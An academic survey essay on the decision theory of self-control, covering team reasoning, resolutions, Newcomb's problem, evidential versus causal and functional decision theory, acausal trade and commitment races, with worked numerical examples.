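In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold starts from the usual model of self-control as a problem among temporal selves. In that model, an early self can influence later ones, but none of them has a rational way to exert willpower. To solve this, Gold applies team reasoning, a theory of how people cooperate in groups. A person who reasons as a member of a team asks what the team should do and then does her part, instead of asking what she should do given what the others will do.

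*Team reasoning, framing, and self-control* describes a single-person version of team reasoning, in which each temporal self can ask either what "I now" should do or what "I, the person over time" should do. In the series of four 60/100 choices, today's self gains 10 by yielding, whatever the later selves do. A self that reasons for the whole person instead compares plans for all four choices.

The answer depends on how the person over time values those plans. If it uses today's discounted values, the best plan is to yield today and wait on the other three occasions, so team reasoning doesn't help. If it gives every date equal weight, always waiting is worth 400, yielding once 360 and always yielding 240, so today's self waits as its part in the best plan.

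Bundling also makes the agent consider the whole series, but at today's discounted values, so the agent waits only if today's choice is strong enough evidence about later ones. An agent that gives every date equal weight doesn't need that evidence. It would wait in a single choice, because the later reward of 100 is larger than the sooner reward of 60. It would also wait today even if it knew it would yield on the other three occasions, because one larger reward and three smaller ones are better than four smaller ones.

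This makes team reasoning more widely applicable, but it leaves more to explain than Ainslie's account does. Ainslie tries to show how waiting could become what the agent values most. Gold describes willpower as the ability to identify with the person who persists over time, but we still need to know why a tempted person would do so when the present self, "I now", has the most to gain by yielding.

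Bermúdez's own solution uses framing, the way an option's description can affect how much people value it. A tempted agent may prefer SS to LL but also prefer "resisting SS and then getting LL" to SS, even though it knows that both descriptions of LL refer to the same outcome. For example, it might value LL at 50 as a delayed reward and at 65 as a successful act of resistance. Decision theorists usually regard such preferences as inconsistent, but Bermúdez argues that they can be rational because different descriptions bring out different reasons.

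Framing, like team reasoning, can work in a single choice, whereas bundling needs a series. But if the agent really values resisting for its own sake, the larger, later reward (LL) was worth 65 all along, and the agent needs no willpower to choose it. If the agent doesn't, we need a reason why it should act on the description that favors LL and not on one that favors the smaller, sooner reward (SS). For example, a tempted person can describe the second glass of wine as a reward for a hard week.

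### Whether a later self owes anything

The philosopher Johanna Thoma considers someone deciding whether to attend a conference in a beautiful city. Beforehand, he most wants to go and work in the evenings. His second choice is to stay at home, and his last is to go and spend the evenings enjoying himself. Once he arrives, he will most want to enjoy himself, but he will still prefer going and working to having stayed at home.

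If he expects to give in, he will stay at home, which is worse by both rankings than going and working. It may therefore seem that his two selves could make a deal in which the earlier self agrees to go and the later self agrees to work.

Thoma doubts that the later self would have any reason to keep its side of the bargain. Suppose a neighbour harvests your field while you are asleep and can't be asked. It might be nice to return the favour, but you don't owe it. Similarly, the earlier self couldn't consult the later one before making the plan.

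Even if both selves are the same person, so that the traveller made the resolution himself, he has now changed his mind, and people may normally revise their plans when they do. Thoma used to dislike driving and planned to avoid it, but she dropped those plans when she began to enjoy it. An agreement also gives you no reason to do something for a partner who no longer wants it, such as helping a neighbour who now dislikes you too much to want your help.

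This is a strong objection to the idea that the selves have made a binding deal. It is weaker against Bratman and Gold, who don't say that one self owes anything to another. Thoma's new attitude to driving lasted, whereas the traveller may regret his evenings out as soon as he gets home. Gauthier could also reply that a traveller who foresees his own behaviour will get to the conference only if he is the kind of person who keeps such plans. On this reply, he benefits only if he correctly predicts what he will do.

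### Letting new information cancel a plan

An agent that never reconsiders will sometimes be stubborn. It can reduce this risk by making a conditional resolution, which it will drop if it learns something important. Suppose again that an emergency might make SS worth 160. The table shows what the agent's options are worth five days ahead if it keeps its resolution.

| Arrangement | No emergency | Emergency |
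|---|---|---|
| SS removed | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Penalty of 11 on SS | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| Resolution that an emergency cancels | 14.3 | 26.7 |

The conditional resolution does as well as either form of precommitment when there is no emergency, and better when there is one. But it works only if the agent can keep it and recognize an emergency.

Bratman thinks a person must reconsider a plan if she discovers that she can't carry it out. Gauthier says people may reasonably change their minds when circumstances differ from what they expected or when their values change. His exception for changed values is too broad to help people resist temptation, because a craving can change what a person values.

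One rule is that a change cancels a resolution only if the agent didn't foresee it. A dieter who knew that dessert would look good has no reason to drop her diet when it does, but she does have a reason if her doctor unexpectedly tells her to gain weight. Under this rule, though, the woman in the toxin puzzle should drink the toxin if she somehow formed the intention to, since nothing unexpected has happened by the afternoon. Bratman therefore can't accept the rule as it stands, but Gauthier and McClennen can.

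The rule is also hard to apply when temptation changes people's beliefs. A smoker may sincerely think she has just realized that one cigarette won't hurt. Deciding in advance which facts would count would help, as would waiting before acting on a new one. In the 60/100 choice, the agent could safely accept any reason that would have convinced it more than 12 hours before SS was due, when it still preferred LL.

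### Promises to oneself

A promise to a friend is hard to escape, partly because only the friend can release the person who made it. Someone who promises herself to stop smoking can release herself at any time, and will want to when she craves a cigarette. If she made the promise to her earlier self, who no longer exists, then nobody could release her, even in an emergency. Thoma's objection also applies, since it isn't clear why she should still owe anything to a self whose opinion she has abandoned.

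Kavka briefly considers whether a promise to oneself could win the toxin prize. He thinks it might help someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from such promises, but he regards such people as strange. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports Howard Sobel's argument that a person who values steadfastness can rationally intend an act that would otherwise be irrational. The promise then works like a penalty, because she would lose something she values by breaking it. Levy rejects a related argument for drinking the toxin, which treats the intention itself as a promise to oneself.

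On Ainslie's theory, a smoker without this pride may still keep her promise to protect her confidence in herself. Bratman objects that keeping it gives her evidence about her later choices but no control over them.

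## Resisting because of what it predicts: Newcomb's problem and self-control

Bratman's objection depends on the difference between causing something and learning that it is likely. Decision theorists have argued about how much this difference matters since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb.

In Newcomb's problem, a woman can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The contents are already fixed when she chooses.

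| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory values an act by what it is likely to cause. The woman can't change what is in the second box, so if she thinks there is a 30% chance it is full, she values taking it alone at $300,000 and taking both at $301,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever probability she gives to the box being full. A friend who could see inside the box would advise her to take both whether it was full or empty.

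Evidential decision theory values an act by what is likely given that the agent does it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Taking one box has the higher value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

People who take one box usually leave much richer than those who take both, so defenders of the evidential answer ask how it can be rational to leave with only $1,000. Defenders of the causal answer reply that the predictor had already given the one-boxers better options, and that each of them still gave up $1,000 by not taking both boxes.

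### The same puzzle with a fixed trait

A tempted agent faces a similar choice if resisting today is evidence that she will resist later but doesn't cause her to. Suppose half of all people have a steady will and wait for the larger reward 97.4% of the time, while the other half have a weak will and wait 2.6% of the time. No one can change which kind of will they have, and the agent doesn't know which kind she has.

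If she waits today, there is a 97.4% chance that her will is steady. Her chance of waiting on any later occasion is then 0.974 × 0.974 + 0.026 × 0.026, or about 0.95. If she yields, it is about 0.05. These are the p and q of the bundling model. In the series of four 60/100 choices, an evidential reasoner therefore compares

waiting: 50 + 0.95 × 41.6 + 0.05 × 29.6 = 91.0

yielding: 60 + 0.05 × 41.6 + 0.95 × 29.6 = 90.2

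and waits. A causal reasoner makes the comparison separately for each kind of will.

| | Waits today | Yields today |
|---|---|---|
| Steady will | 91.3 | 101.3 |
| Weak will | 79.9 | 89.9 |

Yielding is better by 10 in both rows, so she yields. If she thinks the two kinds of will are equally likely, she values waiting at 85.6 and yielding at 95.6. Yet people who wait do slightly better on average than people who yield, because nearly everyone who waits is in the top row.

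### When resisting changes what happens later

The two theories agree if today's choice affects later ones. A woman who resists today may feel more confident when she remembers it next week, or she may begin to form a habit. If the whole gap between p and q comes from such effects, a causal reasoner also values waiting at 91.0 and yielding at 90.2, so she waits. She no longer faces a Newcomb problem, because her choice helps determine what she will get later.

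Most real cases are probably mixed. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, analyses addiction as a Newcomb problem in *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018), a chapter in Bermúdez's edited collection. He proves a condition under which evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices, and describes a model in which they agree. In the four-choice example, they disagree when p − q is at least 0.83 but the part of it that today's choice *causes* is less than 0.83.

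A longer series makes agreement easier. Suppose p − q is 0.9 and today's choice causes a third of that gap, or 0.3. With four or seven choices, a causal reasoner yields. With thirty, she waits, because the gap she needs is only 0.27, less than the 0.3 her choice causes.

Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, describes a game that shows how an act can influence later choices just by being evidence. He asks the members of a lecture audience, row by row, to say "cooperate" or "defect". Each person who cooperates earns a dime for everyone in the room, including herself, while each person who defects earns a dollar for herself alone. He stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played.

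Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate instead of defecting. They have no reason to reward or punish her, since she won't play again. But they use the moves they have heard to guess what others will do, and her move is the most recent. If the players wrote down their moves in secret instead, her cooperation might still be a sign that people like her were cooperating, but it couldn't influence anyone else's move, so a causal reasoner would take the dollar.

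Successive selves resemble the players who speak aloud, as long as the later selves remember what the earlier ones did. This makes Ainslie's theory mostly a causal one, although he describes it in terms of prediction. (The game is a better illustration than an experiment. Players often told Ainslie afterwards that they had been thinking about how they would look to the others.)

It is less clear that people *believe* a lapse will weaken them. When Ainslie asked people trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He concludes that people have little insight into their own willpower. But he has not published the answers in full, and they could also mean that many people resist for some other reason.

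### Whether evidence can be a reason to resist

Bratman set out his objection in "Planning and Temptation", an essay about a pianist who is tempted to drink wine at dinner before each night's performance. Abstaining tonight may be good evidence that the pianist will abstain on other nights, which gives him a reason to expect better performances. But Bratman doesn't see how this evidence gives the pianist a reason to abstain, unless abstaining tonight would help cause him to abstain later. *Guard against temptation* reports that Bratman concluded we must "abandon the standard model" of expected utility to explain how someone can rationally plan to resist.

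*Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws a related distinction between asking what one will do and asking what to do. Evidence bears on the first question, and reasons for acting bear on the second. A dieter who wonders whether she will eat dessert next week can look at her record, as a friend might. If she is deciding whether to eat it, her record doesn't show what is good or bad about eating it.

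But people with weaknesses can't leave prediction out of their decisions altogether. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents have a responsibility to manage themselves, which seems to require taking account of how they are likely to go wrong. He defends this against the objection that predicting your own voluntary conduct evades responsibility for it. A drinker who expects to give in at a party, for example, has a good reason to stay home.

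This supports precommitment more clearly than it supports resisting for the sake of good news. The drinker predicts how she will probably behave at the party and acts to prevent it. The woman with a fixed trait can't prevent anything by resisting. If she takes her later conduct as given, as the drinker does, she finds that yielding today is better by 10.

An evidential reasoner will say that Bratman has assumed what he needs to prove. The pianist wants to play well on later nights, and he should expect to play well if he abstains and badly if he doesn't. The two theories differ on whether that counts in favour of abstaining, so the distinction between evidence and reasons can't settle the matter by itself. Bratman's objection also doesn't apply to the causal version of Ainslie's theory, since he accepts that the pianist would have an ordinary reason to abstain if abstaining now made later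 abstinence more likely.

### Ainslie's explanation of the one-box intuition

As a psychologist, Ainslie asks why so many people feel they should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found the same preference among students in 1992 and attributed it to magical thinking, as if the students believed that taking one box could put the million inside.

Ainslie suggests that people are instead applying a familiar and sensible way of thinking to an unfamiliar case. In his version, the sure $1,000 is the pleasure of giving in to a great temptation just this once, and the uncertain box holds everything the person expects to gain by resisting over time. The reliable predictor is the person herself, who has faced this temptation before and knows how she usually responds. The box is full of expected rewards if she knows she is a "one-boxer", but if she knows she is a "two-boxer",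 it is empty and she can't motivate herself to resist. For example, a drunkard who knows he is one sees no point in staying sober for a single day.

The comparison leaves out the important fact that the dieter's choice today can affect the later choices on which future rewards depend, whereas in Newcomb's problem the million is already in the box or not when the woman chooses. Ainslie relies on this difference when he describes self-prediction as diagnostic thinking that is also causal. He accepts that a strategy suited to repeated choices may be unrealistic for a single choice, but says people follow it anyway because they rarely face a single choice. This may explain why people want to take one box, but it gives them no reason to think that taking one box is right.

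*Models of preference reversals and personal rules* (Arló-Costa, 2005), a commentary on Ainslie's earlier work, examines whether his theory can solve Newcomb's problem. It also compares his theory with other theories of how people choose, which Arló-Costa thinks accommodate preference reversals at least as well.

Nozick later proposed a compromise in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the book from which Ainslie quotes the problem. A person who is unsure whether causal or evidential theory is right should give some weight to each. Nozick also gave weight to what an act symbolizes, which the following calculation omits. For the woman with a fixed trait, evidential reasoning favours waiting by only 0.8 in the four-choice series, while causal reasoning favours yielding by 10. She should therefore wait only if she gives evidential theory more than nine-tenths of the weight. In a series of thirty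 choices, evidential reasoning favours waiting by about 23, so a weight of about three-tenths is enough.

### Already knowing one's inclination

Even an evidential reasoner has no reason to resist if she would learn nothing new from resisting. This is the basis of the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s to answer a common objection to evidential decision theory.

In the usual example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Evidential theory seems to advise a woman not to smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the gene. That looks absurd, since abstaining wouldn't remove the gene. Defenders of the theory reply that the gene makes people smoke by making them want to. Once she notices the wish to smoke, the "tickle", she already has the evidence that smoking would give her, so the theory no longer advises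 her against smoking.

Eells wanted to show that evidential reasoners would choose sensibly in such cases. Applied to the woman with a fixed trait, the same argument removes her reason to wait. She yields whether her feelings before she chooses make her certain that her will is steady or certain that it is weak. In the first case p and q are both 0.974, and in the second both are 0.026.

The conclusion depends on complete or nearly complete certainty. The next table shows what an evidential reasoner does if her feelings leave her only partly sure that her will is steady.

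| Confidence that her will is steady | p − q | 4 choices | 7 choices | 30 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | waits | waits | waits |
| 90% | 0.76 | yields | waits | waits |
| 98% | 0.41 | yields | yields | waits |
| 100% | 0 | yields | yields | yields |

The results are the same if she is equally sure that her will is *weak*. When many choices are at stake, even a small doubt about her will gives her a reason to wait. The tickle defence therefore seems to limit the mechanism to people who are at least a little unsure of their own will. Monterosso's angel removes that uncertainty by announcing the smoker's future.

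A confident person may also find it hard to stay confident. Suppose a woman facing seven choices is 98% sure that her will is steady. Evidential reasoning favors yielding. But if she notices herself leaning towards yielding, she has evidence that her will is weak, so her confidence drops and p − q grows. Once she is less than about 97% sure, she has a reason to wait again. If she leans towards waiting, her confidence rises and the reason disappears. She may hover around the point where the two options are equally good, like the people Ainslie describes as being in "genuine suspense" about what they will do.

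On these assumptions, overconfidence tends to correct itself during deliberation, but despair doesn't. A person who is sure that her will is weak leans towards yielding, takes this as confirmation, and then has even less reason to resist.

Proponents of the tickle defence could object that this treats deliberation and the trait as separate influences. If both kinds of people reasoned the same way and always acted on their conclusions, waiting would be no evidence about anyone's will. For waiting to be evidence, the trait has to affect whether a person acts on her conclusion, and she may not be able to feel that effect in advance. This is plausible for self-control, since people often don't know how firm a resolution is until they have tested it.

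The defence fails against the causal version. By next week the woman may have forgotten what she felt today, as Bénabou and Tirole's drinker does, and remember only what she did. Resisting today then improves her later opinion of herself, even if she learns nothing from it now.

### Experiments on acting for good news

People sometimes choose acts for what they reveal, even when the acts change nothing. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a long life, and others that tolerating it for a shorter time was. On the second attempt, the students' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had been told was a good sign. Keeping an arm in cold water can't improve a person's heart, and most of the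 students denied that they had tried to change their times.

In a second experiment, the students read about an imaginary election. Some read that the result would depend on how many of their own party's supporters voted, and others read that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. A single vote had the same effect in both versions, but more students said they would vote in the first, where their decision could be a sign of what like-minded people would do. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

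These results make it more believable that people resist temptation partly because of what resisting predicts. They don't make doing so look rational, since the cold-water result seems to depend on self-deception. A student who deliberately keeps her arm in the water learns how determined she is but nothing about her heart, just as someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "fair" learns nothing about the weather.

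Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested when people make this mistake. They thought people could treat a deliberate act as if they were merely observing it, but only if the situation was vague enough to leave room for doubt. In four experiments, participants tracked dots on a screen after learning that a certain speed was a sign of intelligence. They shifted towards that speed when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it was precise.

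If resisting temptation worked the same way, keeping an exact record of one's conduct would weaken the motive to resist. Ainslie expects clear rules and records to strengthen it. His answer to Quattrone and Tversky suggests why the two cases differ. He considers Calvinists, who believe that God has already decided whom to save and that good conduct is a sign of having been chosen. Critics say a Calvinist who does good to see the sign is fooling himself. Ainslie replies that the good conduct may still be valid evidence, if what distinguishes the saved is being able to do good, whatever their reason.

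This is a good account of willpower, whether or not it is true of salvation. Deliberately enduring cold water is no sign of a healthy heart, but someone who deliberately refuses a drink has still refused it. A woman who refuses because she wants evidence that she can stay sober will have the same motive tomorrow, and it may work again. The evidence is much weaker if she regards tonight as a special test, because she then learns only how she behaves when she thinks she is being tested.

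## Choosing a policy in advance, and cooperation without causal contact

In Newcomb's problem, the woman chooses before she knows what is in the second box. In 1984 Derek Parfit described a case in which the agent already knows what the predictor did. A man's car has broken down in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her once they arrive. He has no money with him, she can't make him pay later, and he cares only about surviving and keeping his money.

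In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the fare at $1,000. They suppose that dying would be as bad for him as losing $1 million, and that the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying when he promises to pay.

| What he would do in the city | Chance of a lift | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $10,990 |
| Keep the money | 1% | $990,000 |

Once he reaches the city, though, paying would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. Under causal decision theory, he should therefore keep the money. The same is true under evidential decision theory, because he already knows he is safe, so paying would not be evidence of anything good. If he knows in the desert that he won't pay, he can't honestly promise to, and the driver will almost certainly leave him there. A man who would pay does better on average as long as the driver predicts correctly more than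 50.03% of the time.

A causal reasoner would bind himself in the desert if he could. A device that forced him to pay would cause the driver to rescue him, so it would be worth about $979,000 to him. But Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, points out that a man with such a device has an extra option and so faces a different problem from the original one, which was what he should do without the device.

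Greene also argues that the man's trouble comes only from being predictable, not from having detectable beliefs or intentions. The driver would still leave him if she saw that he sincerely intended to pay but expected him to change his mind. The billionaire in the toxin puzzle, by contrast, pays for the intention itself. The hitchhiker's problem therefore has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with both boxes open. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes if they could see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from how the stories are told, since cheating someone who saved your life also seems wrong.

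### Deciding as if the forecast depends on the decision

Yudkowsky and Soares think the man should pay even without a commitment device. Their functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure that other people may also be working through. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they do the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate driver has worked out what the man's procedure will produce, so when he imagines it producing "keep the money", he must imagine her forecasting that too. Even when he is safely in the city, he therefore compares an expected loss of $990,000 from keeping the money with one of $10,990 from paying, and he pays.

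Functional decision theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. Like causal decision theory, it allows a woman to smoke if she has a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, because the gene isn't a forecast of her decision. The same seems true of the woman whose steady or weak will is a fixed trait. The trait influences her choice but doesn't depend on her reasoning, so she should yield unless her later selves will choose by the same reasoning she uses now.

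Yudkowsky and Soares consider their theory's main drawback, compared with causal theory, to be that it requires reasoning about logical impossibilities, which nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do. If a procedure produces "pay", it does so as a matter of logic, just as the sum comes to 7336, yet the agent has to ask what would follow if the procedure produced something else. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people manage such reasoning fairly well in practice.

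### Paying when it is too late to benefit

Updateless decision theory, associated with Wei Dai, generalizes the idea. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe. It judges policies by the beliefs it had before it observed anything, and then follows the best one whatever it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to choose among policies, though this makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

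A case called counterfactual mugging shows what this can cost. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks a man for $100. If it lands heads, she gives him $10,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now suppose the coin has landed tails. The man knows that he won't get the $10,000 and that paying will leave him $100 poorer. Updateless decision theory still tells him to pay.

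This is harder to accept than paying the driver. The hitchhiker is alive because he is someone who pays, whereas this man gets nothing for his $100. Someone who thinks he should refuse can still agree that he should have committed himself to paying before the toss, if he had the chance. They disagree with the updateless theorist only about what he should do now that he knows the result.

It is also unclear how much the agent should ignore. If the predictor used a digit of pi instead of a coin, the man might have to reason as if he couldn't calculate it. Christopher Meacham proposed a theory of this kind in 2010, which values a policy S at

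V(S) = Σ c₀(w : S) × u(w)

Here c₀(w : S) is the probability the agent initially assigns to the possible world w if it follows S, and u(w) is how good that world would be. If "initially" means before the agent had any evidence, the agent might think it just as likely to meet a predictor who fines people for being willing to pay, and its best policy might then, strangely, be to refuse. Greene objects that using these initial beliefs changes what the agent knows, when the theory should instead change the time from which the agent judges its plans. Under his own theory, the right plan is the one that would have been best at the beginning.

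### Should an ideal agent need to bind itself?

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended a more orthodox view in 2004. According to Greene, they argued that rational people who lose out in such cases do so because they can't bind themselves, not because they are irrational.

The Satan's Apple problem doesn't involve a predictor. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden. Adding one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she does better to eat each piece, whatever else she eats. She therefore eats them all and loses Eden. Her preferences never changed and she learned nothing new, but she would have done much better by binding herself in advance to stop after a thousand pieces.

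Greene agrees that the ability to bind oneself is valuable, but he denies that agents are punished for lacking it. A hitchhiker with enough charm could get a lift without paying, but that wouldn't mean the driver punishes other people for lacking charm. She responds to what she expects them to do. This reply works well for the hitchhiker but is weaker against Satan's Apple, where nobody responds to a prediction and Eve does badly only because she makes the best choice every time.

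Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theories with medicines, which researchers judge by their results. If an experiment varies only the act and holds the driver's forecast fixed, people who keep the money end up $1,000 richer. If it varies the theory that people follow and lets the driver respond to it, people whose theory requires paying usually get home, and the others usually don't. Greene thinks the second experiment is the right test of rationality. He finds it odd that being rational should still be a handicap once we have allowed for false beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities.

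To keep the test fair, he excludes cases that reward people just for holding a particular theory. The case of the driver is allowed because she cares only whether the man will pay.

A causal theorist can accept both results and still deny that the second settles what to do in the city, because the best way of deciding may sometimes lead to an act that isn't the best available. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the book containing Greene's paper, calls this focus on single choices the orthodox view.

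### New information and new preferences

The hitchhiker wants the same things in the city as he did in the desert, but he now knows he is safe. He would give up $1,000 to save his life and would rather not give it up for nothing. An updateless agent avoids the conflict by judging its policy as if it didn't know it was safe.

The agent facing the 60/100 choice has a different problem. It learns nothing between making its plan and wanting to break it, so ignoring recent information can't help. Meacham's formula replaces the agent's present beliefs with its initial ones, but it uses a single utility function u, and this agent's u changes as SS gets closer. If the agent chooses a policy by the values it has when SS is due, it takes SS. To wait, it needs a further rule that earlier values take priority, and being updateless about information gives it no reason to adopt that rule.

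Such a rule would sometimes be bad. *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, an online essay about Ainslie's work, gives the example of a person who knows she will be forced to take a pill that will make her want to kill people. She has good reason to protect her present values from her later ones. But a reader's comment on the essay describes a boy who could save $10 for ten years and then buy every Ninja Turtle toy. It would be silly to hold him to that plan, because by then he won't want the toys.

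Greene's test has the same limit, because an experimenter can't measure success until somebody decides which values count. In a separate part of his dissertation, Greene argues that rationality requires complete neutrality between times. But an agent that gave every date equal weight would wait even if it chose one act at a time, so it wouldn't need a policy.

Choosing a policy can still help a tempted agent when its earlier self acts on a forecast of what it will do. Suppose that five days ahead, the agent can pay the fee that binds it to LL and reduces LL from 100 to 90. It pays if it expects to take SS, and otherwise leaves itself free. When SS is due, the agent values being bound at 45 and waiting freely at 50. If its policy is to take SS, it will usually find itself bound, and if its policy is to wait, it will usually find itself free. So waiting is the better policy even by the tempted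 self's own values, provided the earlier self's forecasts are right more than 75% of the time. The tempted self is then in the hitchhiker's position. If the agent has no way to bind itself, no earlier act depends on the forecast, and the tempted self does better by its own values to take SS.

### Cooperating with a similar reasoner

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason in exactly the same way. The players sit in separate rooms, can't communicate, and play only once.

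| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal reasoner defects, because she can't affect her twin's choice and defecting gains her $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. An evidential reasoner cooperates because her own choice is strong evidence of her twin's. A functional reasoner also cooperates. She thinks that she and her twin are carrying out the same reasoning, and asks which conclusion it should reach.

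An evidential reasoner will cooperate here if the two choices match more than 50.05% of the time, so the twins needn't be perfect copies. The threshold rises to 71% if mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 5 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator.

Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of thinking "superrationality". It can lead people to act differently even when they all follow the same rule. The wiki entry *Acausal Trade* describes one of his games, in which twenty players can each ask for a billion dollars, but a player gets it only if nobody else asks. The best rule they can all follow is to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, whereas if they all asked, nobody would win.

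Acausal trade extends the idea to agents that have different aims and may not even know of each other's existence. Suppose one agent mostly values time, another mostly values space, and each may find itself in a world rich in what the other wants. Each could do better overall if both had a policy of using spare resources to promote the other's aims. They would need to predict each other well, because neither can punish the other for cheating. *Acausal Trade* adds that both must be powerful enough to offer something worthwhile. An agent must also weigh what it gives up by helping against the chance that a suitable partner exists.

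### Temporal selves as partners

*Acausal Trade* mentions that one agent may live in the other's future, which suggests a comparison with a person's temporal selves.

| | Separated agents | Temporal selves |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | may reason identically or have little in common | share a character, but only some of them face temptation |
| Prediction | each must predict the other | earlier selves predict later ones, which remember instead |
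| Causation | none in either direction | earlier selves affect later ones, never the reverse |
| Memory | none in common | later selves remember earlier choices, imperfectly |
| Aims | may differ completely | mostly the same, but each gives extra weight to its own present |

Similarity between selves could explain some of the waiting that Ainslie attributes to self-prediction. Suppose that in the series of four 60/100 choices, every self is in the same state and reasons in the same way. Today's self then can't consistently suppose that it will yield and the others will wait. It must choose between always waiting, worth 91.6, and always yielding, worth 89.6, so it waits, even if the later selves will remember nothing. But real people are more tired or hungry on some days than on others. If the selves know how many choices remain, their situations also differ, and the last self has no reason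 to wait.

Much of this reasoning is unnecessary because a causal reasoner can already influence later selves, by locking up the wine or by setting an example they will remember. The comparison with causally separated agents matters more when a later self has to return an earlier one's favor. The later self can't affect what the earlier one did, but the earlier one may have acted on a prediction of what the later one would do.

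Greene gives the example of a man who usually runs four laps but can't face that today, so he makes a deal with himself to run only three. The deal gets him out of the house only if he believes he will stop after three. But he knows that once he has run three laps, a fourth will seem like the best thing to do, so he expects to run all four and stays at home. He would be better off if he were the kind of person who keeps such deals.

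One might advise him to stop after three so that he will believe himself next time. Greene doubts that this works, because the man will know that he stopped only to influence his later beliefs, and he can always decide to ignore that and do what seems best. This also challenges Ainslie's theory. Ainslie could answer that the man will have the same motive for stopping next time, so his record remains good evidence. That answer is convincing only if the man expects to keep caring about his credibility.

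*On Defecting On Yourself*, another online essay inspired by Ainslie, treats trust in oneself as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Its author counts finishing work at the planned time as cooperating and staying late as defecting, and reports getting more done when past and future selves can rely on one another. Trust in past selves matters too. A person afraid of poison might want to test each meal when it is in front of her, even though she would rather never test than test every meal for life. She would most like to test "just this once", but doing so makes her promise never to test again less believable.

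The essay also describes a runner who keeps going by swearing to stop at the next lamppost, then picking another when he gets there. On Greene's account, he should soon stop believing himself. The trick apparently works for him, which is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can be less accurate, or less demanding, predictors of themselves than the comparison assumes.

One commenter on the essay rejects the whole picture. He thinks of himself as a single being extended through time, and says his selves today and tomorrow should no more conflict than his left and right hands. He goes to the gym because he planned to, unless he has learned something that gives him a reason to reconsider. This is a good description of someone with no conflict to settle, but it is less useful to the 60/100 agent, whose preferences do conflict. Another reader makes this point by asking where such conflicts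 come from.

Even if we accept the comparison, cooperation between selves requires each to get something it values. The self facing SS benefits from cooperating if later selves will wait too, or if an earlier self would otherwise have bound it. In a single choice with no earlier forecast, it gains nothing by cooperating, however similar it is to the self that made the plan.

### When everyone wants to commit first

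Two separate agents can race to bind each other, but an agent's earlier and later selves can't, because the earlier self always moves first. Suppose two agents are dividing $100. If neither commits itself, they split the money equally. If only one commits to demanding $80, the other does best to accept $20. If both commit to demanding $80, they can't agree, and both get nothing.

Let x be the chance that the other agent commits. Committing is worth 80(1 − x), and staying flexible is worth 50(1 − x) + 20x, so committing is better if x is below 0.6. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits 60% of the time, they both end up with nothing 36% of the time, and each gets $32 on average. Both would be better off if neither could commit, because each would then get $50.

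Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Better prediction doesn't necessarily remove it. An agent that foresees the other's demand for $80 will give way, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought about the other. The earlier it commits, the less it knows, so it may demand more than the other could accept, or bind itself to a threat it would have dropped after an hour's thought.

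One remedy is to make commitments conditional. An agent could commit to splitting equally with anyone who will do the same, and to refusing any smaller share. The other agent then gains nothing by demanding $80, provided it knows of this commitment before making its own. The two must also agree about what is fair. If each believes firmly that it deserves $60 and refuses less, both get nothing.

Making failure less costly helps the agents only if it doesn't encourage them to demand more. If both got $10 when their demands clashed, each would commit 75% of the time, and their average gain would fall to $27.50.

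An agent could instead refuse unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose it thinks $50 is fair and the other agent demands $60. If it accepts with 80% probability, the other agent gets $48 on average, slightly less than from an equal split. This removes the incentive to demand too much, but two agents who honestly disagree about fairness will still reach a deal four times out of five.

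## Commitment over time in artificial agents

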